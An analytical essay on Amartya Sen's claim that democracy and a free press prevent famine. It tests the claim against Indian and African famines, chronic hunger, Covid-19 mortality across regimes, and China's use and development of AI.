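- "Independent" excludes colonies, and also Ireland in the 1840s. Ireland elected members to the British parliament, but Sen counts its famine as one under alien rule.
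- "Democratic" means more than majority voting. Sen also requires legal rights, free discussion, and a fair chance for every side to present its case before an election.
- "Relatively free" allows for a press with some restrictions, provided that newspapers can report hunger and blame the government for it.

The claim is compatible with widespread hunger in democracies and with autocracies avoiding famine, as many have for long periods.

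### Starvation without a shortage of food

Sen explains famine as a loss of the means to get food, which can happen even where there is enough for everyone. Most people in a poor country either grow their food or buy it with their wages. For a farm labourer with no land,

food he can buy = days of work × daily wage ÷ price of grain

Suppose a labourer normally works 20 days a month for 3 rupees a day, and grain costs 1 rupee a kilo. He can buy 60 kilos a month for his family. If a drought cuts his work to 8 days and the price of grain doubles, he can buy only 12 kilos. These figures are invented, but they show how a labourer can lose 80 per cent of his food when the harvest has fallen by much less.

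British officials in India noticed this long before Sen. Baird Smith, who reported on the famine of 1860–61, called India's famines "rather famines of work than of food" (Dreze 1988, *Famine Prevention in India*). In 1880 a government commission proposed a remedy that India was still using a century later. The authorities would offer hard work at a subsistence wage to anyone who came, and free relief to people who could not work. Officials could not check the circumstances of millions of applicants, but few people would do hard labour for so little unless they needed it. Workers could buy grain with their wages, and traders would bring in more from other regions to sell to them. The British wrote this plan into the Famine Codes, which set out how local officials should recognise a famine and respond to it.

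The free relief can also reach the people it is meant for. Dreze and Sen (1989), in *Hunger and Public Action*, list everyone who received it in three villages in Gujarat during the drought of 1987. All but one of the 26 recipients clearly had no property and no able-bodied adult in the household.

Dreze and Sen describe what can happen when a government abandons relief work in a crisis. Ethiopia's public works had helped avert a large famine in 1982 and 1983. As a much bigger famine approached in 1984, the relief agencies moved food from the works to emergency feeding centres. Hundreds of thousands of people lost their jobs or went on working without pay, while the new centres struggled to get supplies.

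Preventing a famine is usually cheap. The blogger Daniel Davies illustrates Sen's reasoning with rough figures in *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005). A famine might threaten the poorest tenth of a country, who consume perhaps 3 per cent of its output. Their consumption falls below what they need to live, but not to zero, so the government might save them by redirecting about 1.5 per cent of national output. A disaster that ruined half the population would cost far more. But if the usual cost is anywhere near 1.5 per cent, even a poor government can afford it, and prevention depends on whether the government knows about the danger and has a reason to act.

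### Bengal in 1943 and Maharashtra in 1972–73

In Bengal, food grain cost almost four times as much in 1942–43 as it had in 1939–40, and rural labourers' wages fell far behind. According to Sen's figures, the province had considerably more food in 1943 than in 1941, when there was no famine. *The Bengal Famine and the Nationalist Case for Food* puts the death toll at 3.5 million and describes starving villagers who walked to Calcutta and died on the pavement beside grand hotels.

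The government never invoked the Famine Codes. The governor, Sir T. Rutherford, told the viceroy that declaring a famine would have obliged the government to provide the relief the codes required. Neither man depended on Indian votes. Wartime censorship also limited what newspapers could print, until The Statesman, a British-owned paper in Calcutta, published photographs of the dying in August 1943.

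Some economists reject Sen's account of the food supply. In a fierce polemic, *Toxic famine research and how it suppresses its critics*, Bowbrick (2020) argues that other economists and statisticians have repeatedly refuted it. The dispute matters for relief policy because, if Bengal was short of food, cash payments would have pushed prices up further and the government would have had to bring in grain as well. But a shortage would do little to excuse the government, which avoided declaring a famine because it did not want the duty to relieve one.

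Maharashtra, a state of more than 50 million people in western India, had three droughts in a row between 1970 and 1973. The government created jobs on public works and paid the workers in cash. At the peak, about 5 million people had these jobs, roughly a tenth of the state's population. Food consumption fell substantially, but all classes shared the loss fairly evenly. Dreze found that starvation did not follow and that the damage to nutrition was not very great. India managed the crisis with little foreign help.

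The government also made the serious mistake of banning private trade in grain between states and promising to supply the grain itself, when it could not deliver enough. Smugglers made up the shortfall because grain sold for much more in Maharashtra than elsewhere, and officials ignored the smuggling. The wages therefore saved people partly because the trade ban failed. Dreze counts Maharashtra's relief effort among the most successful of its kind but warns that it was not typical.

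The contrast with Bengal fits Sen's claim, but the two cases differ in many ways besides democracy. Bengal's famine came during the Second World War, with the Japanese army in neighbouring Burma. Independent India also learned to stabilise food prices by selling grain from public stocks. In the drought of 1987–88, grain production per head was about 13 per cent below its recent average, but prices rose by less than 10 per cent. The commission of 1880 had expected prices to triple in a time of great scarcity.

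Dreze's history also weakens Sen's statement that India's famines "disappeared suddenly" when democracy arrived. After the famines of 1896–1900, India had few others until 1943, even though it was still a colony and, on official figures, food production per head fell by about a third between the 1890s and the 1940s. The Famine Codes are probably part of the reason. Dreze and Sen reply that it took political pressure to put the codes into effect. An official could choose not to declare a famine in 1943, but after independence the opposition and the newspapers would have held him to account for that choice. This seems right about Bengal, although it means that democracy completed a system of famine prevention that colonial administrators had begun.

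India's size also helps it avoid famine. A drought in one state leaves others with grain and tax revenue to spare, and the central government has transferred large sums to the states that need them. The small countries of the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, were not part of a larger country that could help them in this way when their crops failed in the early 1970s. Greater food production explains less of India's success in avoiding famine. According to UNU-WIDER, a United Nations research institute, famine persisted in sub-Saharan Africa at a time when the region had about as much grain per person as India.

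### Newspapers and relief in Indian states

Comparing Indian states avoids some of these difficulties, because they share a constitution and a central government. Besley and Burgess (2002), in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, began with a model of what politicians gain from helping people in trouble. In the model, a politician who ignores flood victims loses votes only if enough people hear about it and then vote. The model therefore predicts more relief where citizens are better informed and more active in politics.

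The economists Besley and Burgess tested this using data from sixteen Indian states for 1958 to 1992. They looked at how much food each state government distributed and how much it spent on disaster relief, allowing for the size of the shocks each state had suffered. They found that both were greater where more people bought newspapers and where politicians were more accountable at elections.

This is better evidence for Sen's mechanism than the contrast between Bengal and Maharashtra, since it covers many droughts and floods under one political system. It measures the relief governments provided, not the lives they saved. The effect of newspapers is also hard to separate from that of literacy, because people who can read may be better at pressing their demands in other ways. In *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, an essay critical of Sen, Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003) argues that journalists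 have little incentive to write for people who cannot read them. In Kerala in 1981, 71 per cent of women and 86 per cent of men could read, compared with 26 and 55 per cent in India as a whole. A free press may protect an illiterate village much less than Sen's claim suggests.

### Bihar in 1966–67

The hardest case for Sen within India is Bihar, one of the country's poorest states. In 1966–67 its grain harvest was about 54 per cent of the average for 1961–65. India imported large amounts of grain, most of it American food aid, but the grain available per head in Bihar still fell by about 30 per cent.

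In May 1967 nutrition researchers surveyed seven villages in four districts of the state. They found the following average intakes, in calories per day:

| Effect of the drought | Cultivators | Labourers |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 1,840 | 1,210 |
| Moderate | 1,740 | 1,280 |
| Least | 2,660 | 2,280 |

Labourers in the worst-hit villages ate 47 per cent less than labourers in the least affected ones, while for cultivators the gap was 31 per cent. Sen's account of famine predicts this difference, because labourers depend on wages. Myhrvold-Hanssen uses the same figures against Sen's claim about democracy. Sen had earlier identified famine by a sudden collapse in how much people eat and by far greater suffering in some groups than in others, and Bihar had both.

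Whether this was a substantial famine depends on how many people died, and the records conflict. A sample survey of births and deaths shows no noticeable rise in mortality for Bihar as a whole. But officials registered about a third more deaths in 1967 than in 1968, and infant mortality roughly doubled in the worst-hit districts. According to Myhrvold-Hanssen, the registered death rate was 13.9 per thousand in 1967, compared with about 10 in a normal year, which would mean about 200,000 extra deaths in a population of 52.5 million. The true figure could be higher, because officials clearly missed many deaths; even the normal rate they registered was lower than India's average twenty years later. Still, 200,000 is about a fifteenth of the toll in Bengal.

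Officials were reluctant to admit any starvation. Critics of the government alleged 2,353 starvation deaths across India, nearly half of them in Bihar. At one point the government accepted 217, but it later reclassified these as suicides by "voluntary starvation". Dreze, Sen's co-author, found "precious little evidence" for the common boast that nobody had starved. He also cites a hospital study of 49 patients with famine oedema (swelling caused by severe hunger), five of whom died.

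By late February 1967 Bihar met its own official conditions for declaring a famine, but it waited until 20 April, when the rains that make relief work difficult were only two months away. Dreze attributes the delay entirely to politics, especially the general election that February. The election gave the governing Congress party a reason to hide the hunger. Congress then lost power in the state, and the new government, which had less to hide, declared the famine.

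When researchers asked people in Bihar which months had been hardest, most named November to January, before large-scale relief began. Few named February or March. The relief, mainly free meals in schools and village kitchens, thus seems to have worked well once it arrived. A ban on trade between regions did more harm in Bihar than in Maharashtra, because traders in Bihar obeyed it. In August 1967 a quintal (100 kilos) of rice cost 288 rupees in Bihar but less than 90 in Punjab.

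Dreze has no doubt that Bihar would have suffered massive starvation without relief. The case therefore partly supports a modest version of Sen's claim, that an elected government will act before a famine kills millions. It counts against his stronger statement that such a government "cannot help but" make a serious effort to prevent one, because the effort came several months late and many people probably died as a result. Relief failed more plainly in Assam in 1974–75. Dreze points out that the warning system mainly tracked signs of drought, which was not the cause of that crisis.

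### Disputes over democracy and famine in other countries

Outside India, much of the argument is about which countries count as democracies. In a 1999 book, Sen named Zimbabwe as a poor democracy that had never had a famine. By 2005 its president, Robert Mugabe, was holding corrupt elections and his government was harassing journalists. Davies argued that Zimbabwe still fitted Sen's claim, because opposition parties won seats and the newspapers would have reported a famine. The country had come close to famine in 2002–03. Aid agencies averted it, although ruling-party officials withheld food from opposition supporters.

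Davies complained that a rule which can count Mugabe's Zimbabwe in its favour has probably been worded so that nothing can refute it. Scott Martens, who commented on the post, thought the reasoning was circular, because if a democracy has a famine, Sen's defenders can say that it was not a functioning democracy. The way to avoid this is to classify countries by their elections and newspapers before checking whether anyone starved.

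Sudan is the most awkward case for Sen on that test. It had competitive elections and a free press between 1986 and 1989, while an exceptionally severe famine struck the south. Myhrvold-Hanssen notes that southerners had too few seats in parliament and that the press largely ignored them. One reply is that civil war prevented voting in many southern constituencies, so the victims did not live in a democracy even if people in the capital did. This explains the famine well, but it also implies that a country can hold real elections and still let a distant minority starve. The claim should therefore be about who can vote and be heard, not just the type of government.

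Martens made the same point in general terms. If 90 per cent of voters don't care that the other 10 per cent are starving, elections put no pressure on the government. Davies thought the Irish famine should already have taught Sen this. Sen limited his claim to "independent" countries, which excludes Ireland, but the people who starved there, much like the southern Sudanese, depended on politicians who needed other people's votes.

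Some countries without democracy have also avoided famine. Davies cites Kenya, and Dreze and Sen include Kenya's response to the drought of 1984 among Africa's successes. In Nigeria, which had a military government in 1973–74, newspaper reports helped bring relief to the drought-stricken north. In Malawi, Davies writes, officials were often too frightened to tell the leadership about hunger, but the Women's Movement spoke up and prevented at least one famine. These cases suggest that accurate news can help even where nobody can vote the government out. They don't contradict Sen, who never said that only democracies escape famine.

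Foreign aid and trade have also become more important. Ó Gráda (2007), in *The Ripple that Drowns?*, observes that public action, markets and food aid together limited deaths when crops failed in southern Africa in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Some poor democracies may therefore have avoided famine in recent years as much because of outside help as because of pressure from voters.

Davies would replace the slogan that democracies don't have famines with the claim that a government has no excuse for a famine if it cares about its people and controls its territory. He agrees with Sen that democracies are much more likely to care, and adds some reasons why other rulers may not. A ruler who knows that food prices are about to rise can make money from it. If he waits until television shows people dying, foreign donors will send cash, which is easier to steal than rice. A free press can also raise false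 alarms, though these do much less harm than missing a real famine. Senegal once had to return foreign aid and apologise after local news reports persuaded its government that a famine had begun.

### Chronic hunger

Sen and Dreze themselves stress that a free press protects people much less well from chronic hunger than from famine. Starving villagers make the news, but slightly thin children who die of infections that better-fed children would survive do not, because they die a few at a time, everywhere, every year. Reporters can find these deaths only in statistics, which change little from year to year.

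Dreze and Sen compared India's death rate with China's to show how much this matters. In the mid-1980s about 12 Indians in every thousand died each year, compared with 7 in China. India had 781 million people in 1986, so the number of extra deaths was

(12 − 7) ÷ 1,000 × 781 million = 3.9 million a year

The highest estimate they considered for deaths in China's famine was 29.5 million. At 3.9 million a year, India passed that number in less than eight years, without a famine and without much attention from its newspapers.

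The gap in deaths reflects disease, dirty water and a lack of doctors as well as hunger. China had one doctor for every 1,730 people and India one for every 3,700, and China's were spread more evenly between town and country. Simple death rates also depend on the ages of the population, but life expectancy was also much higher in China, at between 65 and 68 years in 1981, than in India, where it was only in the mid-50s.

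Supporters of the Lee thesis could reasonably cite this comparison. In ordinary years, China's unelected government provided its poor with better food and medical care than India's elected one did, and it achieved most of this before its economy began to grow fast. But Kerala had the same constitution as the rest of India, and its life expectancy in 1981 was about 68 years for women and 64 for men, close to China's. Kerala had put money and political effort into schools, health care, land reform and cheap food for the countryside. A democracy could therefore come close to China's results, although most of India did not.

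China's achievement also depended on what its leaders happened to believe. After the market reforms of 1979, they let much of the rural health system decay, and villagers who valued it could not vote to keep it. The share of village production brigades offering cooperative health insurance fell from 90 per cent in 1977 to about 34 per cent in 1985. Incomes were rising fast, but death rates stopped falling and may have risen.

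India's elected governments have sometimes made chronic hunger worse. India Together, an Indian news site, complained that around the turn of the century the government was holding record stocks of grain and trying to keep prices up while people in drought-stricken areas went hungry. High prices benefit farmers with grain to sell. Those farmers and the people hurt by the policy could all vote, but the farmers knew exactly what they stood to gain.

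Even deaths from outright starvation can escape notice when they are few and scattered. FiftyTwo, an Indian magazine, reports that activists in the state of Jharkhand track hunger, but that most states have no such network. Officials can deny that anyone is starving when nobody investigates. Sylvia Karpagam, a public health doctor in Bengaluru, said that the system tries to deny starvation deaths while civil society tries to prove them.

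### When elections and newspapers protect people

Democracy protects people best when the harm is as visible as a famine. Chronic hunger is much harder to see, and so are hidden debts like South Korea's in 1997 and faults that only an AI system's developer can observe.

Voters must also be able to blame someone for the harm. The Famine Codes made this easier by giving officials a definite duty to declare a famine and provide work. A government that had failed in this duty could not easily blame the weather, which is why Rutherford avoided the declaration in 1943 and why Bihar's officials argued over the cause of each death. Blame is harder to assign when a child dies of measles because she is underfed, since failures by the clinic, the school, her parents' employer and those who run the water supply all contributed, and it is hard to campaign against all of them.

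For public pressure to work, the remedy has to be cheap enough for a government to adopt quickly. A few months of relief wages will stop a famine, and politicians can show results before the next election. Ending chronic hunger takes decades of spending on health, schools and land reform, some of it against the interests of powerful people. Democracies can support such a programme, as Kerala's voters did, but a newspaper scandal is rarely enough to start one.

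Finally, the victims must have enough votes themselves or be people whom other voters care about. India's rural poor are so numerous that no party can ignore them, and they have relatives in the towns. The southern Sudanese had neither advantage. A free press in a distant capital does little for people in their position unless its readers are willing to pressure the government to help them.

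## Covid-19 under open and closed governments

A famine develops over months, and governments have known for centuries how to relieve one. With Covid-19, they had a few weeks to act, and at first nobody knew how it spread or how many it would kill. The pandemic therefore tests whether elections and a free press still protect people when a disaster is fast and unfamiliar. Governments had to notice the outbreak and warn people, restrict contact before the virus spread widely, and change course once vaccines and new variants made early policies obsolete. A ruler who can confine people without asking a parliament ought to be better at restricting contact, but Sen's argument is mainly about warning people and correcting policy.

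### The first weeks in Wuhan

On 30 December 2019 Ai Fen, who ran the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital, received a laboratory report showing that a patient with pneumonia had a coronavirus like the one that causes SARS. She sent a photograph of it to a former classmate. By evening it had reached Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at the same hospital, who warned his own classmates in a private chat group. The hospital reprimanded Ai for spreading rumours. On 3 January police made Li sign a statement saying that he had made false comments and disturbed public order. He later caught the virus and died on 7 February.

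The city did announce a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December, but said it had no clear evidence that the disease spread between people. It reported no new cases for much of early January, while the province held its annual political meetings. On 14 January the head of the National Health Commission told provincial officials that this was the most severe challenge since SARS, according to internal documents obtained by the Associated Press, but the national government did not tell the public until 20 January that people were infecting one another. The government closed off Wuhan on 23 January. By then, according to the mayor, some five million people had left the city. As in 1959, local officials feared their superiors, who were themselves slow to share what they knew.

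Shengjie Lai and colleagues at the University of Southampton estimated in 2020 that China would have had 66 per cent fewer cases by the end of February if it had introduced its controls one week earlier, 86 per cent fewer with two weeks and 95 per cent fewer with three. These figures assume that the government would have imposed the same drastic measures as soon as it knew. Some of the delay came from ordinary scientific uncertainty, which doctors in an open country would have faced too, but the government chose to wait for the six days after 14 January.

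Taiwan acted on Li's warning. Screenshots of his messages reached a Taiwanese online forum, where an official of the disease control agency read them in the early hours of 31 December. Inspectors began boarding flights from Wuhan that day. Earlier epidemics also suggest that openness helps. *The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries* cites an analysis by The Economist of epidemics from 1960 to February 2020, in which democracies had lower death rates on average. The magazine thought authoritarian governments might be poorly suited to problems that require information to flow freely.

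Information alone did not make governments act, however. Newspapers around the world were reporting on Wuhan by late January, yet many elected governments did little until March. Few voters demanded that their government close schools and restaurants because of deaths in another country.

### How far to trust the death counts

In the first year, autocracies seemed to be doing better. *Political regime, data transparency, and COVID-19 death cases* (Annaka 2021) found that more democratic countries tended to have more officially reported Covid deaths per head by December 2020, with a correlation of 0.38. But a government can lower its reported deaths by testing few people or by counting only deaths in hospital. Researchers therefore prefer to estimate excess deaths, as they do for China's famine, by subtracting the deaths expected in normal times from all deaths. This measure includes people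 who died at home without a test and those who died of something else because hospitals were full. It also subtracts deaths avoided, for instance because lockdowns stopped influenza. By the end of 2021 governments had reported about 5.4 million Covid deaths, while estimates of excess deaths ranged from 12 to 22 million, according to *Mortality risk during the COVID-19 pandemic is shaped by human development* (2026).

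Neumayer and Plümper (2022), in *Does ‘Data fudging’ explain the autocratic advantage?*, compared reported Covid deaths with excess deaths, month by month, in 93 countries that published their total deaths. They allowed for recorded infections, age, vaccination, income, the strictness of Covid restrictions and the quality of administration. More democratic countries reported more Covid deaths but had slightly fewer excess deaths, though the latter difference was only marginally significant. The gap between the two counts was 12.7 deaths per 100,000 people a month larger in the most autocratic countries than in the most democratic ones, or about 6,350 more unreported deaths a month in a country of 50 million.

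Some governments concealed deaths crudely. Belarus never reported more than 11 Covid deaths a day before 18 August 2021, and Turkey stopped publishing its total deaths from all causes. When a country hides that total, the World Health Organization estimates it with a model that uses the official Covid count as an input, so the estimate is probably too low.

Not everyone accepts that false figures explain the apparent advantage. An essay on Transforming Society, an academic publisher's blog, describes research that found fewer Covid deaths in autocracies up to September 2020, even after allowing for government transparency, the quality of death registers and testing capacity. Such adjustments are a weaker check than comparing reported deaths with excess deaths. But Neumayer and Plümper's study is also limited, because it compares countries with similar numbers of recorded infections. It therefore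 largely leaves out a government's success in preventing infections, which is where an autocracy might be expected to do best.

### Early restriction

China did prevent infections. From January 2020 it quarantined travellers, traced contacts and locked down any place with an outbreak, a policy known as zero-Covid. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025) identified five jurisdictions that openly aimed to eliminate the virus: Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan. After adjustment for age, these five had on average 2.1 fewer deaths per 100,000 people than expected in 2020 and 2021, while the other 188 jurisdictions had 166.5 more than expected. At the average rate of those 188, China would have had about 2.3 million excess deaths.

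Three of the five are democracies. Taiwan tracked the phones of people in home quarantine and avoided a lockdown in both years. New Zealand kept every arriving traveller in a quarantine facility for 14 days and used short, strict lockdowns to stop outbreaks. South Korea never announced a goal of elimination, but it kept infections very low in 2020 through mass testing and contact tracing that used phone and bank card records. These measures seriously restricted movement, assembly and privacy, but the press in all three remained free to criticise the government, and South Korea and New Zealand held national elections in 2020. Containing the virus therefore did not require the control over newspapers and opposition parties that Lee defended.

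Geography helped them. In Boyd and colleagues' data, islands averaged 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000, compared with 194.3 for other countries. South Korea is almost an island, since its only land border is closed. China has long land borders, and no large continental democracy matched its record, although Canada's Atlantic provinces went for long periods without local cases. Most continental autocracies did not match it either. Singapore could barely control the spread among foreign workers, who lived in crowded dormitories and had no vote.

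### Narita's estimate and its critics

The best evidence for an autocratic advantage comes from Narita, who studied the pandemic with the same instrumental variables he had used to study growth. He estimates that one standard deviation more democracy caused 22.4 more excess deaths per 100,000 between 2020 and 2022, about a quarter of the average toll. The standard error is 8, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 7 to 38. Democracy also lowered economic growth by about 0.9 percentage points a year in the same period.

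Narita attributes the extra deaths mainly to weak early controls. He looked at what each government had done in 13 areas, such as schools, workplaces and travel, by its tenth confirmed case. A one-standard-deviation increase in democracy reduced the share of areas with any measure by 9.3 percentage points, or about one of the 13 areas, and made the measures less strict. Democracies were no slower to introduce their first measure, and if anything were quicker. Comparing governments at their tenth case is imperfect, because that case came early in countries with busy airports, when few governments anywhere had acted. But Narita got similar results from the average strictness of controls over all of 2020.

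The link from democracy to deaths is less secure. Covid killed mostly old people, and democracies tend to have older populations. Narita's headline figure seems to come from the version of his analysis without control variables such as median age. Brown, Dattilo and Rockey (2025), in *Explaining international differences in excess mortality due to Covid-19*, found that a population ten years older could expect about 50 more excess deaths per 100,000 in 2020 alone, more than twice Narita's effect of democracy. (Age may matter less among countries at similar levels of development. Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, found that adjusting for age barely changed the ranking of the countries he studied.)

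China and the United States weigh heavily in Narita's main estimate, as they do in his work on growth. He used The Economist's estimates of excess deaths, which rely on modelling where official data are poor. His figures stop at the end of 2022, near the peak of the wave that followed zero-Covid, so they leave out many of China's deaths.

Most other recent studies find either an advantage for democracies or no clear difference. *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2024) linked better democratic institutions to fewer excess deaths in 80 countries in 2020. *Does Democracy Save Lives?* (2025), by the political scientist Elvis Kim, found the same for liberal democracy after allowing for infections that crossed borders and raised death rates in neighbouring countries. *An Ecological Study on the Mortality Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2026) found, in one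 comparison among poorer countries, that the more democratic ones had more Covid deaths, but suggested that older populations were part of the reason.

*Democracy's crisis advantage seems conditional* (2026) helps explain why the results vary. Across 163 jurisdictions, democracies had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, even after adjustment for income, population and preparedness. But the advantage was strong among the 29 islands and too small to distinguish from chance in the other 134 jurisdictions. Democratic governments that can close their borders may make better use of that ability than autocratic ones. The study's seven autocracies under the personal control of one ruler had 229 excess deaths per 100,000, compared with 160 elsewhere. Geography may also explain much of that gap, because the average for all non-island jurisdictions was 193.

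Brown and colleagues tested how well dozens of national characteristics predicted excess deaths in 162 countries in 2020. An increase of one standard deviation in the rule of law, meaning reliable courts, police and contracts, was associated with 24 fewer deaths per 100,000. Accountability to voters predicted excess deaths no better than chance. This is a difficulty for Sen's argument, because a country can have honest courts and officials without free elections, as Singapore does. Overall, the evidence weighs against the claim that autocracies were generally better at saving lives, but outside island countries the advantage of democracies is small, and honest administration may explain much of it. Autocracies did impose wider and stricter early restrictions, although the governments with the best results included both democracies and autocracies.

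### The end of zero-Covid

By September 2021 China had fully vaccinated a billion people. Its own vaccines worked less well against Omicron, the highly contagious variant that emerged late that year, and the government authorised foreign mRNA vaccines only for expatriates. Elimination was becoming more burdensome and less likely to last. In May 2022 researchers published a model projecting 1.55 million deaths from an uncontrolled Omicron wave, and recommended opening in planned stages. That month the party's top leaders promised to fight anyone who questioned or distorted the zero-Covid policy.

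Omicron spread anyway. The government eased some rules on 11 November. Protests against lockdowns broke out in several cities later that month, and on 7 December the government abandoned the policy. It was winter, and only about 40 per cent of people over 80 had received a booster. Roughly nine in ten people in mainland China caught the virus within weeks.

China's disease control agency confirmed about 81,000 Covid-19 deaths in hospital up to 30 January 2023. *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID policy* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews four national estimates of the real toll. The lowest comes from *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Huang and colleagues, 2023) and the highest from *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (Xiao and colleagues, 2023). Teams led by Raphson and Jha produced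 the other two.

| Team | Evidence | People and months covered | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Online searches about mourning and funerals | Everyone, December to February | 0.71 million |
| Raphson and Lipsitch | Obituaries | City dwellers, December and January | 0.92 million |
| Jha and colleagues | A survey about deaths in the family | Everyone, December and January | 1.35 million |
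| Xiao and colleagues | Obituaries and online searches | People aged 30 and over, December and January | 1.87 million |

All four estimates are uncertain, and Xiao and colleagues' range runs from 0.7 to 4.4 million. Death registers are available only for small areas. In one Shanghai town of 66,703 people, officials registered 317 deaths in two months, against an expected 125. In a Shanghai district they registered 20,990, when about 7,650 would have been normal. Deaths at more than two and a half times the usual rate fit the higher national estimates better than the lowest one, though two places in one city may not be typical. *Estimate of COVID-19 Deaths, China, December 2022–February 2023* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2023) puts the toll at 1.41 million, based on a model of how the virus spread. About 1.4 million is a reasonable best guess, some 17 times the confirmed hospital deaths.

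Even so, 1.4 million deaths is about 100 per 100,000 people, fewer than many countries lost in 2020 and 2021. Huang and colleagues estimated that China had 1.48 million fewer deaths than normal under zero-Covid, partly because restrictions prevent other deaths too. If that is right, the final wave cancelled most of the gain and left China's total close to normal. (Another estimate, cited in *Sex- and age-specific differences in excess mortality in China* (2025), puts excess deaths at over four million by the end of 2022. It compares them with the average for 2015 to 2019, so it probably counts the effects of an ageing population as excess.)

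The case against China's government is therefore that it wasted much of its early success. After most people were vaccinated, it had a year to protect the oldest and plan an exit, but it spent part of that year silencing people who said an exit was needed. New Zealand, Australia and Taiwan had also relied on closed borders, but they reopened in stages, with more effective vaccines. New Zealand's High Court ruled in April 2022 that the lottery for quarantine places had unjustifiably kept some citizens out of the country. But Singapore's government, which also curbs its critics, began easing restrictions in August 2021, so such a government can still correct a policy in time. China's leaders eventually gave way after protests and rising infections, but by then they had no time to prepare.

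### Emergency powers afterwards

China's controls also gave local officials a tool they could use for other purposes. Everyone needed a green health code on their phone to travel or enter buildings. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou turned the codes of more than 1,300 bank customers red. Many of these customers were trying to protest about their frozen savings. After a public outcry, the city punished five officials.

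*No Place to Hide?* (2026), a review of research on global catastrophes, notes that societies tend to become more authoritarian during and after crises. In March 2020, Hungary's parliament gave Viktor Orbán's government the power to rule by decree, with no end date. The government gave up these powers in June, took emergency powers again in November and extended them until 2022. Just before they were due to expire, it amended the constitution so that a war in a neighbouring country could also justify an emergency. It then declared a new emergency over the war in Ukraine and renewed it for years.

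New Zealand's main Covid law originally required parliament to vote every 90 days to keep it from expiring. The government lifted the last restrictions in August 2023.

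## AI in China

The officials in Zhengzhou who turned bank customers' health codes red used a crude tool. Police forces across China also buy facial recognition, and Chinese companies now make AI models that come close to the best American ones. This record supports two arguments that could revive the Lee thesis. The first is that political control speeds up AI development. The second is that rulers can use AI to learn what is going wrong in their country, so they no longer need a free press to prevent disasters.

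### Facial recognition and unrest

Economists have usually expected autocracies to be bad at innovation, since inventors fear that the ruler will seize what they build, and rulers fear that new technology will weaken their power. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) argued in *AI-tocracy* that facial recognition is different because it helps the police identify protesters, which gives the ruler a reason to pay for it. A company that sells it to the police gets money and often government data, which it can also use to develop commercial products.

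The four economists gathered records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, nearly 3 million government contracts, and the software releases of 7,837 companies that make facial recognition. In 2018, a police department in Heilongjiang province signed one of these contracts, for a system covering at least 30 million people.

Police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When a prefecture (the level of government below a province) had about 18 more incidents than usual in a quarter, its police signed roughly 0.7 more facial recognition contracts in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7. To check that the unrest caused the purchases, the economists used weather as an instrument, because it affects whether people take to the streets when unrest is breaking out elsewhere in China. This gave an effect almost twice as large.

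Testing whether the purchases reduced later unrest was harder, since the police buy most where they expect trouble. The economists therefore compared how strongly the weather affected unrest in places with more and less of the technology. One standard deviation more facial recognition cut the effect of protest-friendly weather by a quarter, though the true reduction could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to a half. The same increase in facial recognition and high-resolution cameras together cut it by half. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no clear difference, so the results probably don't just reflect better-run places being calmer.

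The suppliers benefited too. Two years after its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a company had released about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent. Some of these were for shops and other commercial customers. The company also became three times as likely to start exporting.

This is good evidence that repression can fund one branch of AI, but it doesn't show that a freer government would have done worse. Police contracts signed in quieter times also led companies to produce more commercial software, though perhaps slightly less than contracts signed in times of unrest. The benefit probably came from having a large customer with a lot of data, whatever its motives. Beraja and colleagues mention DARPA, the American military research agency whose work led to the internet, as a democratic parallel. Democracies buy surveillance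 systems as well. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) examined six such systems, including British facial-recognition vans and American licence-plate readers, and found weak oversight in democracies and autocracies alike.

A country with strict privacy laws would still find it hard to give a company data on 30 million people. China's advantage here comes from weak privacy protection, and jailing opposition politicians or censoring newspapers would not add to it. Most of the new products were small improvements on existing technology. Beraja and colleagues explicitly reject the idea that China's AI innovation is mainly due to repression.

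The results on unrest count against the return premise. Protest was the main cause of South Korea's move to democracy in 1987. If a government can use the wealth and technology that growth brings to prevent protests, its people may become rich without ever gaining the power to demand their liberties.

### China's position in late 2026

Facial recognition is a small part of AI, and the models that matter most for the AI transition are general-purpose ones that can write, program and do research. Many Chinese companies publish the weights of such models (the numbers a model learns in training) so that anyone can download and run them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models like these took to match scores that closed models had reached. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot,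 was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other estimates put the gap higher. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026) takes its figure from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind in the spring of 2026. These estimates cover different models and dates, but all put the gap at less than a year. The German broadcaster DW notes that China was once as much as five years behind. China's lead among open-weight models is weaker evidence of ability, because the leading American companies keep their best models closed and sell access to them.

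People disagree about how China caught up, but most of the explanations have little to do with curbs on liberty. The government subsidises the industry, and the universities train large numbers of engineers. Sen listed both public incentives and mass schooling among the East Asian growth policies that a democracy could also adopt. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, emphasises competition, contrasting America's three leading companies with dozens of strong and changing rivals in China. Such competition is very different from the top-down discipline that Lee recommended, and it fits poorly with the argument that the race with China is a reason to centralise American AI.

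Foreign restrictions and foreign technology also shaped AI development in China. The United States limits sales of the most advanced chips to China. According to DW, this led Chinese companies to concentrate on open models that were "good enough". Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, suggests that the low price of these models could undermine the American bet on having the most capable ones. The restrictions presumably also slowed Chinese developers, so the gap might have been smaller without the restrictions.

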